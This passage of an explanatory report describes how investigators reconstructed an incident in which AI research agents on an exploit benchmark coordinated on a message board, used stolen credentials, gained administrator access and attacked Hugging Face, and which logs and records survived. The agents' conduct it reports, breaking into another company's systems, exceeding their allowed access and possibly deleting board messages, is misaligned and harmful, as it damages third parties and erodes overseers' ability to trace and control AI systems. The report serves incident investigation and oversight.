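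To test the method, they hid known times one by one and estimated each from the others. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates matched them to within a few minutes. But known times tend to cluster, so most of the tests covered parts of a run where times were easy to estimate. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours, and errors of several hours are possible near the start or end of a transcript.

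Hugging Face, the target of the attack, reconstructed about 17,600 actions from its own logs. Server logs normally record when each request arrived, and OpenAI's agents would have had to break into the logging system to change them. But the logs can't show an agent's reasoning or the message board discussion that led to a request, so the two kinds of record complement each other. Wijk and colleagues relied on the timelines from Hugging Face and OpenAI for some technical details of the attack.

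An auditor could also use Hugging Face's logs to check independently whether OpenAI's transcripts were complete, by drawing 100 of the 17,600 actions at random and looking for each one in the transcripts. The message board couldn't provide this check because it would miss any agent that never used it, but such an agent would still have left traces on Hugging Face's servers. Matching would be harder, since many agents shared stolen credentials and sent requests through other companies' machines.

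This sort of comparison revealed the link between the two companies. Apart from the replaced credentials, Hugging Face had found the name of OpenAI's package server and the outside storage account that the agents had used in its own investigation. Each company had part of the evidence for several days before anyone combined it.

### Which records survived and what the gaps cost

| Record | What survived | What the gap cost |
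|---|---|---|
| Messages on the main board | A copy from 20 July, apparently almost complete | Agents had held administrator access by then, so nobody can exclude deletions |
| Transcripts with reasoning | A bit over 90% of the activity on the board | Thousands of messages without a record of the agent posting them |
| Times of single actions | Estimates | An uncertain order of events in some runs |
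| Reasons why runs ended | None available to the investigators | No explanation for the mass exit on 12 July |
| The board before 6 July | One transcript from 26 June | No independent account of the first takeover of the server |
| The research model | An encrypted copy that researchers couldn't use | No experiments on what caused the behaviour |

The largest gap in the reconstruction is why agents ended, because the reasons weren't recorded. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped together, including all eleven that the AI analysis had ranked as the main coordinators of the attack. The attack lost momentum afterwards. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed the agents, but they don't know what it was and didn't examine the ends of the transcripts to confirm it. Without a recorded reason, it is impossible to tell whether a safeguard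 worked, a machine failed or someone stopped the runs for an unrelated purpose. Investigators could have looked this up quickly if a registry had included a field for why each agent ended.

The gap before 6 July may be due more to limited access than to lost data. OpenAI told the investigators that moving to a fresh server had erased the old board, but wrote in its technical report that it had preserved the old server's storage. Both can be true if the old messages survive in a copy that the investigators never saw. The investigators had to accept OpenAI's word that nothing critical to the incident happened between 26 June and 6 July, a period that includes the alert of 27 June.

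OpenAI had a strong reason to lock away the research model, which had just helped to break into another company, but this kept investigators from testing their explanations. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among them. It also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. Both findings suggest that impossible tasks and long runs led agents to join the scheme, but they are correlations. Running the same model many times on solvable tasks, or with the board removed, would have been a much better test, even though it couldn't recreate the original runs. GPT-5.6 Sol was still available, but it had powered only about 5% of the agents involved.
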